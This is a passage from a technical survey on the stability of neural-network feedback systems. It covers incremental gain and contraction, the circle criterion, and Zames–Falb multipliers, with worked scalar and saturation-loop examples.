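$$(a\,\Delta v_i-b\,\Delta v_j)^2+4ab\,\Delta z_i\,\Delta z_j\ \ge\ 0 .$$

If $\Delta v_i$ and $\Delta v_j$ have the same sign, both terms are nonnegative. If they have opposite signs, $\Delta z_i\Delta z_j$ is at least $\Delta v_i\Delta v_j$, so the left-hand side is at least $(a\Delta v_i+b\Delta v_j)^2$. Setting $a=b=1$ doubles the coefficient of the product. In the example, adding one constraint of this kind to the slope restrictions lowers the bound from 1.2528 to about 1.24. The new bound is still well above 1.1817, but computing it doesn't require exponentially many conditions.

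### Cost and later work

Testing whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete. Vahedi Noori and colleagues therefore use a stricter test, which requires the matrix to be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with no negative entries. A semidefinite program can handle this condition, and the bounds remain valid. The two tests are equivalent for matrices up to size 4. The incremental conditions for $n$ neurons involve matrices of size $2n$, so the relaxation can lose accuracy with three or more neurons, although it lost none to four decimal places in the example.

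The number of conditions is a greater obstacle. For ten neurons, $4^n$ is more than a million. Removing the redundant conditions leaves 512, but for 50 neurons even the shorter list has more than 500 trillion.

Exact answers probably require some exponential computation. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) reduces MAX-2SAT, the problem of satisfying as many two-variable clauses as possible, to computing the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with a single input. This implies that the Lipschitz constant for quadratic programs that depend on a parameter is hard even to approximate closely.

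Keeping two copies without the complete set avoids the exponential growth, but Li and colleagues cite running times that still grow with the sixth power of the number of neurons and memory that grows with the fourth. Doubling the number of neurons would then multiply the time by 64 and the memory by 16. With two copies, a network of 100 neurons also has 200 points and 19,900 chords between them, so in practice one has to select which chords to use.

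Work since 2024 has mostly applied parts of the complete set to one input or one trajectory at a time. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) cites the $2^n$ conditions but uses a simpler class of constraints, leaving the complete set to future work. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (2026) extends such a class to products of ReLU signals at different times. Its matrices must satisfy sign conditions on their entries, which take much less computation to check than copositivity.

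Khalife and colleagues consider the complete set too computationally demanding to use for all the hidden neurons of a network, so they divide the neurons into blocks of limited size and link only neurons in the same block, using a relaxed copositivity condition. A block can contain neurons from several layers, or neurons from one layer whose incoming weights point in similar directions. Neurons that stay on or stay off throughout the given region need no constraints. To save time, they use the blocks only in the final computation of the output bounds and treat neurons separately when bounding the hidden layers.

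The method bounds reachable sets, not Lipschitz constants, but the same blocks would be valid for two copies of a network. A block that contains both copies of a neuron already implies the neuron's slope restriction, because that restriction is a sum of two products, each with one factor from each run. Larger blocks would add links between neurons without requiring the exponentially many conditions of the complete set.

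## Stability of one trajectory and stability of pairs of trajectories

A feedforward network computes its output once, but a recurrent network, or a machine controlled by a network, feeds its state back into itself at every step, so a small error can die out, persist or grow. In a nonlinear system, whether the error dies out depends on which reference trajectory we compare against.

### Finite gain, offset gain and incremental gain

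A system $H$ turns an input signal $u=(u_0,u_1,\dots)$ into an output signal $H(u)$, and the size of a signal is $\lVert u\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_k|u_k|^2}$. *Multiplier analysis of Lurye systems with power signals* (Heath and Carrasco, 2024) distinguishes three properties of increasing strength.

A system has finite gain if some constant $h$ satisfies

$$\lVert H(u)\rVert\le h\,\lVert u\rVert\qquad\text{for every input }u$$

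when the system starts at rest. This compares the output with zero.

Finite offset gain makes the same demand around the equilibrium of every constant input. Each constant $\bar u$ must have an equilibrium output $H_0(\bar u)$, and a system that starts at that equilibrium must satisfy

$$\lVert H(\bar u+w)-H_0(\bar u)\rVert\le h\,\lVert w\rVert\qquad\text{for every }\bar u\text{ and }w,$$

with one $h$ for all of them.

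Finite incremental gain compares any two inputs:

$$\lVert H(u)-H(u')\rVert\le h\,\lVert u-u'\rVert\qquad\text{for every }u\text{ and }u'.$$

Finite gain and finite offset gain are defined relative to a fixed reference, while incremental gain is a Lipschitz constant for signals and therefore a property of pairs. For signals that never die out, the incremental gain inequality has to hold up to every finite time. Finite incremental gain usually comes with incremental stability, which means that two trajectories under the same input converge to each other wherever they start.

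For a function without memory, offset gain and incremental gain are the same, because every input value can be held as a constant input. For a system with memory, the two can differ, because constant signals are only a small part of the signals that could serve as a reference.

For linear systems all three gains coincide. If $x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k$, the difference between two trajectories satisfies

$$\Delta x_{k+1}=A\,\Delta x_k+B\,\Delta u_k ,$$

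which is the original equation with different letters. Any bound on the state in terms of the input therefore also holds for differences. Miller (2025), in *Incremental Gain Computation and Regulation of Discrete-time Positive Luré Systems*, points out that the equality can fail for nonlinear systems.

### A constant input that produces a cycle

Let ψ be the jump function from earlier, which equals $v$ for $|v|\le1$ and 0 otherwise, and consider

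$$x_{k+1}=0.9\,\psi(x_k)+u_k .$$

The sector bound [0, 1] gives $|x_{k+1}|\le0.9\,|x_k|+|u_k|$. Without an input, every trajectory shrinks by at least 10% per step. With an input and $x_0=0$, the triangle inequality for signals gives $\lVert x\rVert\le0.9\lVert x\rVert+\lVert u\rVert$, so the gain from $u$ to $x$ is at most 10.

With the input held at 0.5, a trajectory that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.95 and then to 1.355, where ψ outputs 0 and the next state is 0.5 again. Trajectories that start at different points of this cycle always stay at least 0.405 apart. The system also has no equilibrium for this input. An equilibrium with $|x|\le1$ would have to satisfy $x=0.9x+0.5$, which gives $x=5$, and one with $|x|>1$ would have to equal 0.5. Finite offset gain therefore fails as well.

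The incremental gain is infinite. From $x_0=0$, the input $(1,0,0,\dots)$ produces the states 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, while $(1.001,0,0,\dots)$ produces 1.001 and then zeros. In the $\ell_2$ norm, the inputs differ by 0.001 and the states by 2.06, a ratio of more than 2,000. The ratio grows without bound as the second input approaches the first.

If we replace ψ by any function φ with slopes in [0, 1], differences obey the same inequality as the values did:

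$$|\Delta x_{k+1}|\le0.9\,|\Delta x_k|+|\Delta u_k| .$$

When two trajectories receive the same inputs, the distance between them shrinks by at least 10% per step. The incremental gain is at most 10. With tanh and an input of 0.5, every trajectory converges to about 1.268.

A small change to the system separates offset gain from incremental gain. Feed in the change of the input instead of the input itself:

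$$x_{k+1}=0.9\,\psi(x_k)+u_k-u_{k-1} .$$

Under any constant input, the last two terms cancel and the state decays to zero. The offset gain is at most 20, because the change of a signal is at most twice as large as the signal. But when the input alternates between 0 and 1.5, one trajectory alternates between −0.789 and 0.789, and another between −1.5 and 1.5. These two trajectories never converge, although they receive the same input.

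### Contraction

Angeli (2002), in *A Lyapunov approach to incremental stability properties*, studied the stability of trajectories relative to one another instead of relative to an attractor. Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016), in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems*, give the discrete-time version of the definition. Any two trajectories $x$ and $x'$ under the same input must satisfy

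$$|x_k-x'_k|\ \le\ \beta\bigl(|x_0-x'_0|,\,k\bigr),$$

where β grows from zero with the initial distance and falls to zero as $k$ increases. A system is contracting if the decay is exponential:

$$|x_k-x'_k|\ \le\ K\alpha^k\,|x_0-x'_0|\qquad\text{with }K>0\text{ and }0\le\alpha<1 .$$

Lohmiller and Slotine introduced contraction analysis in 1998, starting from the derivative of the dynamics. The matrix of derivatives of the step map determines how an infinitesimally small difference changes in one step. If its norm is at most α at every state, the distance between any two states shrinks at least by the factor α, because every tiny piece of the straight line between them does. Their method also allows the measure of length to vary from state to state. Tran and colleagues proved that, for continuously differentiable dynamics, this derivative test is equivalent to exponential incremental stability,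 so comparing neighbouring trajectories is enough to determine whether a system has this property.

Incremental stability without a fixed rate is weaker than incremental stability with one. The system $x_{k+1}=x_k/\sqrt{x_k^2+1}$ has the solution $x_k=x_0/\sqrt{kx_0^2+1}$, so two trajectories that start a distance $d$ apart are at most $d/\sqrt{1+kd^2/4}$ apart after $k$ steps. This bound goes to zero, but not exponentially, because the step map has slope 1 at the origin.

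Convergence of every trajectory to the same known trajectory isn't enough for incremental stability either. In a planar example by Tran and colleagues, each step halves the deviation from the known trajectory and rotates it by an angle equal to its length. If two deviations have lengths 100 and 103.14 and point in the same direction, then after one step they point in opposite directions, and the distance between them has grown from 3.14 to 101.57. Starting both further out, but still 3.14 apart, makes the distance after one step as large as we like, so no function β of the initial distance can bound it.

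Incremental stability means that, for two copies of the system, the diagonal is stable, where the diagonal is the set of joint states in which both copies have the same state. The Lyapunov function, or energy, depends on both states and in practice is usually the quadratic $(x-x')^\top P(x-x')$ with a positive definite matrix $P$.

### One Lyapunov inequality for values and for differences

The recurrent equilibrium networks of Revay and colleagues have the form

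$$x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bz_k+B_uu_k+b_x,\qquad v_k=Cx_k+Dz_k+D_uu_k+b_v,\qquad z_k=\Phi(v_k).$$

With $D=0$ this is a recurrent network with one hidden layer, and other choices of $D$ put a deep network inside each time step.

Start with values. Leave out the input and the biases, and assume that φ lies in the sector [0, 1]. For a diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries, the term $2z^\top\Lambda(v-z)$ is then never negative. The energy $x^\top Px$ falls at every step if

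$$(Ax+Bz)^\top P(Ax+Bz)-x^\top Px+2z^\top\Lambda(Cx+Dz-z)\ <\ 0$$

for every pair of vectors $(x,z)$ other than zero. As a matrix inequality this reads

$$\begin{bmatrix}A^\top PA-P & A^\top PB+C^\top\Lambda\\[2pt] B^\top PA+\Lambda C & B^\top PB-W\end{bmatrix}\prec0,\qquad W=2\Lambda-\Lambda D-D^\top\Lambda ,$$

and it proves that the state goes to zero from every starting point.

For differences, subtract two trajectories with the same input. The input terms and both bias vectors cancel, which leaves

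$$\Delta x_{k+1}=A\,\Delta x_k+B\,\Delta z_k,\qquad \Delta v_k=C\,\Delta x_k+D\,\Delta z_k .$$

If the slopes of φ lie in [0, 1], then $2\Delta z^\top\Lambda(\Delta v-\Delta z)\ge0$, and the same matrix inequality makes $\Delta x^\top P\Delta x$ decrease at every step. This is the contraction condition of Revay and colleagues. It holds for every input sequence and every choice of biases, whereas the result for values covered only a network without inputs or biases. But Λ must stay diagonal, for the reason given earlier.

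The inequality also ensures that the network is well defined. Its lower right block requires $W\succ B^\top PB$, so $W$ is positive definite, which is the earlier condition for the implicit equation $z=\Phi(Dz+b)$ to have exactly one solution.

In the scalar example, $A=D=0$, $B=0.9$ and $C=1$. With $P=1$ and $\Lambda=0.81$,

$$(0.9z)^2-0.81x^2+1.62\,z(x-z)=-0.81\,(x-z)^2 .$$

Applied to values, this proves $|x_{k+1}|\le0.9|x_k|$ when there is no input, and ψ satisfies the assumption. Applied to differences, it proves contraction with factor 0.9, but ψ doesn't satisfy the assumption for differences. On the cycle, the states 0.95 and 1.355 have $\Delta x=-0.405$ and $\Delta z=0.95$, so the term $1.62\,\Delta z(\Delta x-\Delta z)$ equals −2.09. The distance between the states grows from 0.405 to 0.855 in the next step.

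To bound a gain, add the squared output minus $\gamma^2$ times the squared input. For the scalar system with output $x$ and $\gamma=10$, the certificate is

$$10x_{k+1}^2-10x_k^2+x_k^2-100u_k^2+18z_k(x_k-z_k)=-9(x_k-z_k)^2-0.9(z_k-10u_k)^2 .$$

Summing over time from $x_0=0$ cancels every energy term except the last, which is nonnegative, so $\sum x_k^2\le100\sum u_k^2$. This bounds the gain by 10 when $x_k$ and $u_k$ are values along one trajectory, and the incremental gain by 10 when they are differences between two trajectories. Revay and colleagues prove that every network that satisfies their contraction condition also has a finite incremental gain.

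They also avoided checking a matrix inequality during training. After a change of variables, contraction requires one large matrix to be positive definite. They set this matrix equal to $X^\top X+\epsilon I$, which is positive definite for any $X$ and any small $\epsilon>0$, and compute the network's weights from its blocks. Ordinary gradient descent on $X$ then produces only contracting networks. They trained models with about 118,000 parameters this way on vibration measurements from an F-16 fighter jet.

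### The circle criterion

Control engineers had a frequency test for such loops long before semidefinite programming. Write a Lurye system with one nonlinearity as

$$v=r-Gz,\qquad z_k=\varphi(v_k),$$

where $r$ is an external signal and $G$ is a stable linear system. When the signal $e^{i\omega k}$ enters $G$, the output settles to the same signal times a complex number, $G(e^{i\omega})$. For the interval [0, 1], the circle criterion is the condition

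$$\operatorname{Re}\bigl[1+G(e^{i\omega})\bigr]\ \ge\ \varepsilon\ >\ 0\qquad\text{for every frequency }\omega .$$

The sector bound gives $z_k(v_k-z_k)\ge0$ at every step. Substituting for $v$ and adding up over time leads to

$$\sum_k z_k\,(z+Gz)_k\ \le\ \sum_k z_k r_k .$$

By Parseval's theorem, the left side is the average, over all frequencies, of $\operatorname{Re}[1+G]$ times the squared magnitude of $z$ at each frequency, so it is at least $\varepsilon\lVert z\rVert^2$. The right side is at most $\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert$. Hence $\lVert z\rVert\le\lVert r\rVert/\varepsilon$, and the loop has finite gain.

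The same argument applies to the difference between two trajectories. All the memory is in $G$, which is linear and so acts on differences as it acts on values. The only property of φ used in the argument is an inequality at a single time step, which also holds for differences if φ is slope-restricted. The result is $\lVert\Delta z\rVert\le\lVert\Delta r\rVert/\varepsilon$, a bound on the incremental gain.

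For the scalar example, $G(e^{i\omega})=-0.9e^{-i\omega}$ and $\operatorname{Re}[1+G]=1-0.9\cos\omega$, which is at least 0.1. The test therefore proves a gain of 10 for ψ and an incremental gain of 10 for tanh.

The loop $x_{k+1}=0.5x_k-\varphi(x_k)$ shows the benefit of using the sign of the slopes. Its linear part amplifies a constant signal by a factor of 2, so multiplying the gain of the linear part by the steepest slope of φ does not prove stability. But the real part of $G$ never falls below −2/3, so the circle criterion holds with $\varepsilon=1/3$. The step map has slopes between −0.5 and 0.5, which confirms that the loop is stable.

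The frequency condition and the matrix inequality are two forms of the same test. *Nonlinear Bode Diagrams for MIMO Systems* (Krebbekx, Tóth and Das, 2026) uses the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma to convert the frequency condition into the matrix inequality, because a computer cannot check infinitely many frequencies but can search for a matrix $P$. Replacing the constant weight on the sector inequality with a filter proves finite gain for more loops, but the incremental conclusion then no longer follows in general.

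### Contraction conditions from 2026

In *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026) derive contraction conditions for the two standard types of recurrent network in discrete and continuous time, extending their earlier *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026). They find that activation functions with slopes in [0, 1] admit more weight matrices than those with slopes in [−1, 1], which many earlier conditions assumed, and that continuous time admits still more.

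For a single neuron $\dot x=-x+w\,\varphi(x)$, contraction requires $|w|<1$ if the slopes of $\varphi$ lie in [−1, 1]. If they lie in [0, 1], it requires only $w<1$, so the system is contracting even with $w=-100$. In discrete time, contraction of $x_{k+1}=w\,\varphi(x_k)$ requires $|w|<1$ in both cases.

An example of theirs shows that a slope restriction doesn't guarantee contraction, even when every constant input has a unique equilibrium. The network is

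$$\dot x=-x+\Phi(Wx+u),\qquad W=\begin{bmatrix}0&4\\-4&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

When only the first neuron is on, the energy $\Delta x^\top P\Delta x$ can decrease for every difference $\Delta x$ only if $p_{22}>4p_{11}$. When only the second is on, the condition is $p_{11}>4p_{22}$. No matrix $P$ satisfies both.

With ReLU, this network has exactly one equilibrium for each constant input, and every trajectory converges to it. The equilibrium is unique because $W+W^\top=0$, so the uniqueness condition holds with $\Lambda=I$. To show convergence, let Δv and Δz be the deviations of the neurons' inputs and outputs from the equilibrium. The energy $\sum_i\int_0^{\Delta v_i}\Delta z_i\,d(\Delta v_i)$ falls at the rate $\Delta z^\top\Delta v\ge|\Delta z|^2$, because the contribution of $W$ cancels.

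Under a varying input, trajectories can separate. Choose a bounded input that keeps only the first neuron on for one unit of time, then only the second, and so on in turn. Over two units of time, a small difference is multiplied by the matrix

$$e^{-2}\begin{bmatrix}1&4\\-4&-15\end{bmatrix},$$

which has an eigenvalue of about −1.88. Small differences in that direction therefore grow by 88% every two units, until they are large enough to change which neurons are on.

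### What each property is good for

To check that a system stays inside a safe set, we only need to consider one trajectory at a time. For the scalar system with ψ and inputs of magnitude at most 0.5, the inequality $|x_{k+1}|\le0.9|x_k|+0.5$ shows that a state in the interval [−5, 5] never leaves it. The three-step cycle stays well inside this interval. If a temperature or voltage only has to stay within its limits, it doesn't matter that two trajectories never meet.

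Researchers disagree about how much stability a system needs to tolerate noise. Zames argued in 1966 that a feedback system should have a continuous response, since otherwise noise could change its output drastically. Heath and Carrasco reply that finite gain is often enough. If noise is the only input, finite gain $h$ up to every finite time implies that the long-run root-mean-square output is at most $h$ times that of the noise. The same holds if the other inputs die out, and finite offset gain extends the result to noise added to a constant input. But the result doesn't extend to noise added to a periodic signal. *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities* (Heath, Das and Carrasco, 2025) describes a loop by Fromion and Safonov that has finite gain but at least two attracting oscillations under the same periodic input, so a small disturbance can determine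 which one the loop follows.

Setpoint tracking needs stability around the equilibrium of every constant input. In the setpoint-tracking paper, Pauli and colleagues combine a neural network controller with an integrator, which adds up the tracking error:

$$\xi_{k+1}=\xi_k+r-y_k .$$

At an equilibrium, ξ is constant, so the output $y$ must equal the setpoint $r$. Each setpoint has a different equilibrium, but deviations from any of them follow the same equation, and the slope restriction gives a valid sector about every equilibrium. One $P$ and one Λ are therefore enough to prove tracking for all setpoints and all starting states. Because the weights are diagonal, the same inequality also proves contraction when the reference varies over time, which is more than the theorem states.

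Pauli and colleagues doubt that a trained controller will often pass this global test, because training data cover only a limited region. Their local test uses tighter offset sectors. If the network's only input is the tracking error, that input is zero at every equilibrium, so the same sectors work for every setpoint.

An offset or incremental gain also bounds the remaining error. One of Miller's examples is a population model with five age groups and a nonlinear effect on births and survival. The output is 0.8175 at equilibrium, and the incremental gain, measured here by the largest deviation at any time, is at most 5.07. Disturbances of at most 0.1 can therefore move the output by at most about 0.51 once the transient has died out.

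Showing that a system forgets its initial state requires comparing pairs of trajectories. An observer is a program that estimates the state of a machine from its measured outputs. Its analysis compares the estimate $\hat x$ with the true state $x$, and neither is known in advance. *Observer design for Lur'e-type systems via injection of a reconstructed nonlinear output* (2026) therefore assumes slope limits for each component of the nonlinearity, and in a weaker version only that each component never decreases. Models learned from data also need to forget their initial state, since nobody knows the real system's exact state when the simulation starts.

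Gokhale and colleagues use contraction to combine an observer with a controller. They assume that the plant would contract if the controller used the true state, that the observer contracts for any given input and measurement, and that an observer with the correct estimate follows the plant exactly. The estimate and the true state are then two trajectories of the observer equation under the same signals, so the gap between them shrinks exponentially. This gap acts on the plant as a disturbance that decays to zero, so the plant's state converges to the equilibrium. Although the argument requires stability of pairs of trajectories for the observer, the final guarantee concerns a single equilibrium, and the combined system need not be contracting.

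A contracting system also responds to a periodic input with a single periodic trajectory, which has the same period as the input and attracts all others. Over sufficiently many periods, the map from the starting state to the final state brings any two states closer by a fixed factor, so it has exactly one fixed point, and the periodic trajectory passes through that point. The system with the jump function lacks this property, since its response to a constant input repeats only every three steps.

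Krebbekx and colleagues need this property to extend the Bode diagram, which plots a linear system's gain against frequency, to nonlinear systems. Without a unique periodic response, the gain at a given frequency would depend on the starting state. Once they know that the system preserves the period, they bound the gain with ordinary constraints on values, because the size of a response is measured relative to zero.

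## Constraints that compare a signal with its own past

The inequality behind the circle criterion involves only one instant at a time. Control engineers can prove finite gain for more loops if they also use inequalities that link a nonlinearity's input at one time to its output at another. These inequalities require a slope restriction and compare pairs of points, but both points of each pair lie on the same trajectory. The inequalities generally do not hold for the difference between two trajectories.

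### Shifting the input in time

Suppose φ never decreases and φ(0) = 0. Let $v$ be a signal that is zero except at finitely many steps, and let $z_k=\varphi(v_k)$. Turner starts from the integral

$$F(s)=\int_0^s\varphi(x)\,dx ,$$

which is convex because its derivative φ never decreases. A convex function lies above its tangents, so for any two numbers $a$ and $b$

$$\varphi(a)\,(a-b)\ \ge\ F(a)-F(b).$$

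Now take $a=v_k$ and $b=v_{k-\tau}$, the same signal τ steps earlier, and add up over all $k$. On the right, $\sum F(v_k)$ and $\sum F(v_{k-\tau})$ contain the same terms and cancel. What remains is

$$\sum_k z_k\,v_{k-\tau}\ \le\ \sum_k z_k\,v_k .$$

Shifting the input in time, in either direction, cannot raise its correlation with the output. For example, tanh maps the signal (1, 2) to (0.762, 0.964), and the products of input and output sum to 2.69. Multiplying each output by the previous input instead reduces the sum to 0.96, and multiplying it by the next input reduces the sum to 1.52.

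A sector bound alone does not guarantee that multiplying each output by its own input gives at least as large a sum as multiplying it by the next input. The jump function, which equals $v$ for $|v|\le1$ and 0 otherwise, satisfies a sector bound and maps the inputs (1, 2) to the outputs (1, 0). The sum is 1 when each output is multiplied by its own input and 2 when it is multiplied by the next input.

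If the slopes of φ lie in [0, 1], the remainder $w=v-z$ also never decreases as $v$ grows. The sorting argument for neurons then applies with instants in place of neurons, and $w$ can replace $v$ in the inequality. Choose nonnegative weights $h_\tau$ for the shifts, with a total below 1. Adding the weighted inequalities to the sector bound gives

$$\sum_k z_k\Bigl(w_k-\sum_{\tau\ne0}h_\tau\,w_{k-\tau}\Bigr)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

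The bracket is the output of a filter $M$ with input $w$, and this filter is an O'Shea–Zames–Falb multiplier. It may use future values, since it exists only in the proof and nobody has to build it. At frequency ω it multiplies a signal by

$$M(e^{i\omega})=1-\sum_{\tau\ne0}h_\tau\,e^{-i\omega\tau}.$$

Odd functions, such as tanh and saturation, allow weights of either sign, as long as their absolute values add up to less than 1. The integral $F$ of an odd function is even, so replacing $b$ by $-b$ in the convexity inequality leaves the right-hand side unchanged. The shifted correlation therefore also can't fall below minus the unshifted one. ReLU is not odd, and it violates this lower bound for the signal (−2, 1), where the unshifted sum is 1 and the shifted sum is −2.

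### The stability test

In the loop $v=r-Gz$ from the previous section, the remainder is $w=r-(1+G)z$. Substituting it into the constraint gives

$$\sum_k z_k\,\bigl(M(1+G)z\bigr)_k\ \le\ \sum_k z_k\,(Mr)_k .$$

If the real part of $M(1+G)$ is at least ε > 0 at every frequency, the left side is at least $\varepsilon\lVert z\rVert^2$. The filter at most doubles the size of a signal, so $\lVert z\rVert\le2\lVert r\rVert/\varepsilon$. Setting $M=1$ recovers the circle criterion. (This calculation takes for granted that $z$ has finite size. The full proofs establish that too, either by factorising the multiplier or by increasing the feedback gradually from zero.)

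O'Shea proposed these multipliers in 1966, according to *Zames-Falb multipliers for absolute stability* (Turner, Carrasco and Heath, 2016). Zames and Falb formalized the theory in 1968, and Willems and Brockett did the same for discrete time. Heath and colleagues still describe the multipliers as the widest known class for slope-restricted nonlinearities, but they can't prove the stability of every stable loop. *Existence of stable Lur'e systems for which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb stability test fails* (2026) gives a more general condition for monotone nonlinearities in discrete time, which disproves a conjecture about the test.

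### Why two trajectories break the inequality

Take ReLU and two input signals, each zero after the second step:

$$v=(0,1),\quad v'=(-2,0),\qquad z=(0,1),\quad z'=(0,0).$$

Each trajectory satisfies the shift inequality. The sum for the first is 1 without a shift and 0 with a one-step delay, and both sums for the second are 0. The differences are Δv = (2, 1) and Δz = (0, 1). Their correlation is 1 without a shift, but delaying Δv by one step raises it to 2, so the differences violate the inequality.

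The convexity argument fails because the two trajectories see a different function at each step. Relative to the reference $v'$, the difference passes through

$$\psi_k(u)=\varphi(v'_k+u)-\varphi(v'_k).$$

At the first step the reference is −2, and $\psi_1(u)=\max(0,u-2)$ maps a difference of 2 to 0. At the second step the reference is 0, and $\psi_2$ is ReLU. Both functions are nondecreasing, but they have different integrals $F_1$ and $F_2$, so the sums on the right no longer cancel. The lemma behind LipSDP-Network is false for the same reason, except that there the functions differ between neurons instead of between time steps.

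If a multiplier puts a positive weight $h$ on a delay of one step, the sum $\sum_k\Delta z_k(M\Delta v)_k$ can be negative, however small $h$ is. The sum equals $1-2h$ in this example. Lowering the first value of $v'$ from −2 to $-L$ changes it to $1-Lh$, which is negative once $L$ exceeds $1/h$.

A nonlinearity is positive if its input and output never have a negative correlation. It is incrementally positive if the same holds for the difference between any two inputs and the difference between their outputs. Every function that never decreases is incrementally positive, because the product of these differences, ΔvΔz, is at least zero at each instant. Heath and colleagues report that Kulkarni and Safonov, in a result published in 2002, proved that multipliers do not in general preserve incremental positivity. Miller warns that Zames–Falb multipliers can therefore produce invalid certificates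 for incremental gains.

### References that stay constant or repeat

The proof fails only because $\psi_k$ changes with time, so it still works for references that keep $\psi_k$ fixed. If the reference is an equilibrium, $v'_k$ has the same value $\bar v$ at every step. Then $\psi_k$ is the fixed function $\varphi(\bar v+u)-\varphi(\bar v)$ of $u$, which passes through the origin and has the same slope limits as $\varphi$. The same multiplier therefore gives the same gain bound about every equilibrium.

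The equilibrium also exists and is unique. For a constant input $\bar r$ it must satisfy $\bar v+G(1)\varphi(\bar v)=\bar r$, where $G(1)$ is the factor by which $G$ amplifies a constant. The multiplier condition at frequency zero requires $1+G(1)>0$, because $M(1)$, which is one minus the total weight, is positive. The left-hand side therefore increases strictly with $\bar v$ and takes each value exactly once. Heath and Carrasco conclude that an O'Shea–Zames–Falb multiplier guarantees finite offset gain, and that the bound it gives for ordinary gain also applies to offset gain.

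This conclusion does not apply to multipliers that rely on φ being odd, because the shifted function is usually not odd. For example, tanh changes by 0.20 when its input rises from 1 to 2, and by −0.76 when its input falls from 1 to 0.

In a network of several neurons, multipliers for repeated nonlinearities can also compare one neuron's present with another's past, provided both neurons apply the same function. In *Linear systems with neural network nonlinearities*, Pauli, Gramlich and colleagues (2021) use Zames–Falb multipliers to analyse a network in feedback about a known steady state. They compare each neuron only with its own past, because neurons measured from different reference inputs no longer share a function. The exception is a network without biases whose steady state is zero, where different neurons can still be compared.

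If the reference repeats every $T$ steps, so does $\psi_k$. Its integral $F_k$ is then the same at $k$ and $k-T$, so the sums cancel if the shift is a multiple of $T$. The constraint can fail for other shifts. For example, suppose the nonlinearity multiplies its input by 2 at odd steps and by ½ at even steps, and the input is 1 at odd steps and 2 at even steps. The outputs are 2 and 1, and the correlation over one period is $2+2=4$. A shift of one step raises it to $4+1=5$, while a shift of two steps returns it to 4.

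Altshuller introduced the multipliers whose delays are all multiples of $T$. Heath and colleagues prove that these are the only O'Shea–Zames–Falb multipliers that work for every nonlinearity of period $T$. If a suitable Altshuller multiplier exists and the loop has a response with the same period as its input, that is the only response with that period, and all other responses converge to it.

Altshuller called the existence of such a response well known, but Heath and colleagues found no evidence for this. They prove that the response exists for slope-restricted loops in continuous time whose linear part has finitely many states, if the input is Lipschitz continuous in time and an O'Shea–Zames–Falb multiplier exists. They extend the proof to some systems with delays and leave the general case as a conjecture.

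Requiring a unique response for every period $T$ leads again to the circle criterion. At the frequency $\pi/T$, a shift by $nT$ multiplies a signal by $(-1)^n$, so an Altshuller multiplier is a positive real number there and the stability condition reduces to $1+G$ having a positive real part. In continuous time $T$ can be any positive number, so this condition must hold at every positive frequency.

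### A loop with a saturation

Heath and Carrasco study one loop in which these guarantees disappear one after another. The nonlinearity is the saturation, and the linear part is

$$G(z)=g\,\frac{2z+0.92}{z(z-0.5)},$$

where the argument $z$ stands for $e^{i\omega}$, not for a neuron's output. In the time domain, $v_k=r_k-y_k$ with

$$y_k=0.5\,y_{k-1}+g\,(2z_{k-1}+0.92\,z_{k-2}).$$

The number $g$ sets the strength of the feedback.

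At $g=0.6$, the real part of $1+G$ never falls below 0.078, so the circle criterion applies. It bounds the incremental gain from $r$ to $v$ by 16.32 for any pair of inputs. The multiplier $1-0.66e^{-i\omega}$ lowers the bound to 4.18, but the lower bound holds only for deviations from the response to a constant input.

The circle criterion stops working at about $g=0.65$. At $g=0.8$, Heath and Carrasco use the multiplier $1-0.85e^{-i\omega}$ to bound the gain about every constant input by 12.90.

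At $g=1$ no such multiplier exists, and the frequency $\omega=2\pi/3$ is enough to prove it. Every shift there turns the phase by a multiple of 120°, so $M$ can change the phase by at most 30°. The phase of $1+G$ is about −132°, and $M$ would have to raise it by about 42° to bring it above −90°. Because saturation is odd, Heath and Carrasco can still use the multiplier $1+0.9e^{i\omega}$, which bounds the gain from zero by 31.33. This bound is close to the best possible, because small signals pass through the saturation unchanged and the resulting linear loop amplifies some of them by a factor of 28.58.

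Heath and Carrasco then switch on a constant input of 2.7 at step 1 in one run and at step 2 in another, so the two inputs differ only at step 1. For $g=0.6$ and $g=0.8$, the difference between the outputs decays to zero. For $g=1$, both outputs keep oscillating, one step apart, and never converge to each other.

Iterating the equations shows that $v$ approaches a cycle through about −0.97, 1.89 and 1.19. The same constant input also has an equilibrium at $v=2.7/6.84\approx0.39$, and trajectories that start close enough converge to it. The odd-function multiplier can't rule out the cycle, because the saturation is not symmetric about this equilibrium. It is linear for 0.61 above the equilibrium but for 1.39 below. Over $T$ steps, the outputs of the two runs differ by roughly $0.78\sqrt T$ times as much as the inputs do, so the incremental gain is infinite.

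Heath and colleagues repeat the analysis for five values of $g$. The bounds in the table are for the gain from $r$ to the saturation's output, so they differ from those above.

| g | Finite incremental gain | Gain about any constant input | Gain from zero, φ odd | Unique response to inputs of period 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | proved | 3.76 | 3.39 | proved |
| 0.7 | no proof | 5.73 | 4.69 | proved |
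| 0.8 | no proof | 10.96 | 7.07 | no proof |
| 0.9 | no proof | 121.28 | 12.42 | no proof |
| 1.0 | no proof | no proof | 31.74 | no proof |

At $g=0.7$, Altshuller multipliers exist for the periods 3 and 5, but not for any even period or any odd period from 7 upwards.

Heath and colleagues also simulated the loop, because a missing proof doesn't mean that it behaves badly. They replaced the saturation by a deadzone, which outputs 0 for inputs between −0.2 and 0.2 and has slope 1 outside. The input repeated the values 1, 0.6, −0.6, −1 and 0. At $g=0.7$ the output settled into a cycle of five steps. At $g=0.9$ it followed a pattern of 40 steps but never repeated it exactly. The irregular part was small, about 0.0005 in root-mean-square size compared with 0.41 for the pattern, but nearby trajectories separated at an average rate of 0.012 per step. This rate doubles a small distance in about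 58 steps and indicates chaos. The table's bound of 121.28 also covers this loop, so the loop settles after every constant input, even though it responds chaotically to this periodic one.

The loop of Fromion and Safonov from the previous section shows a similar range of behaviour. Its linear part is

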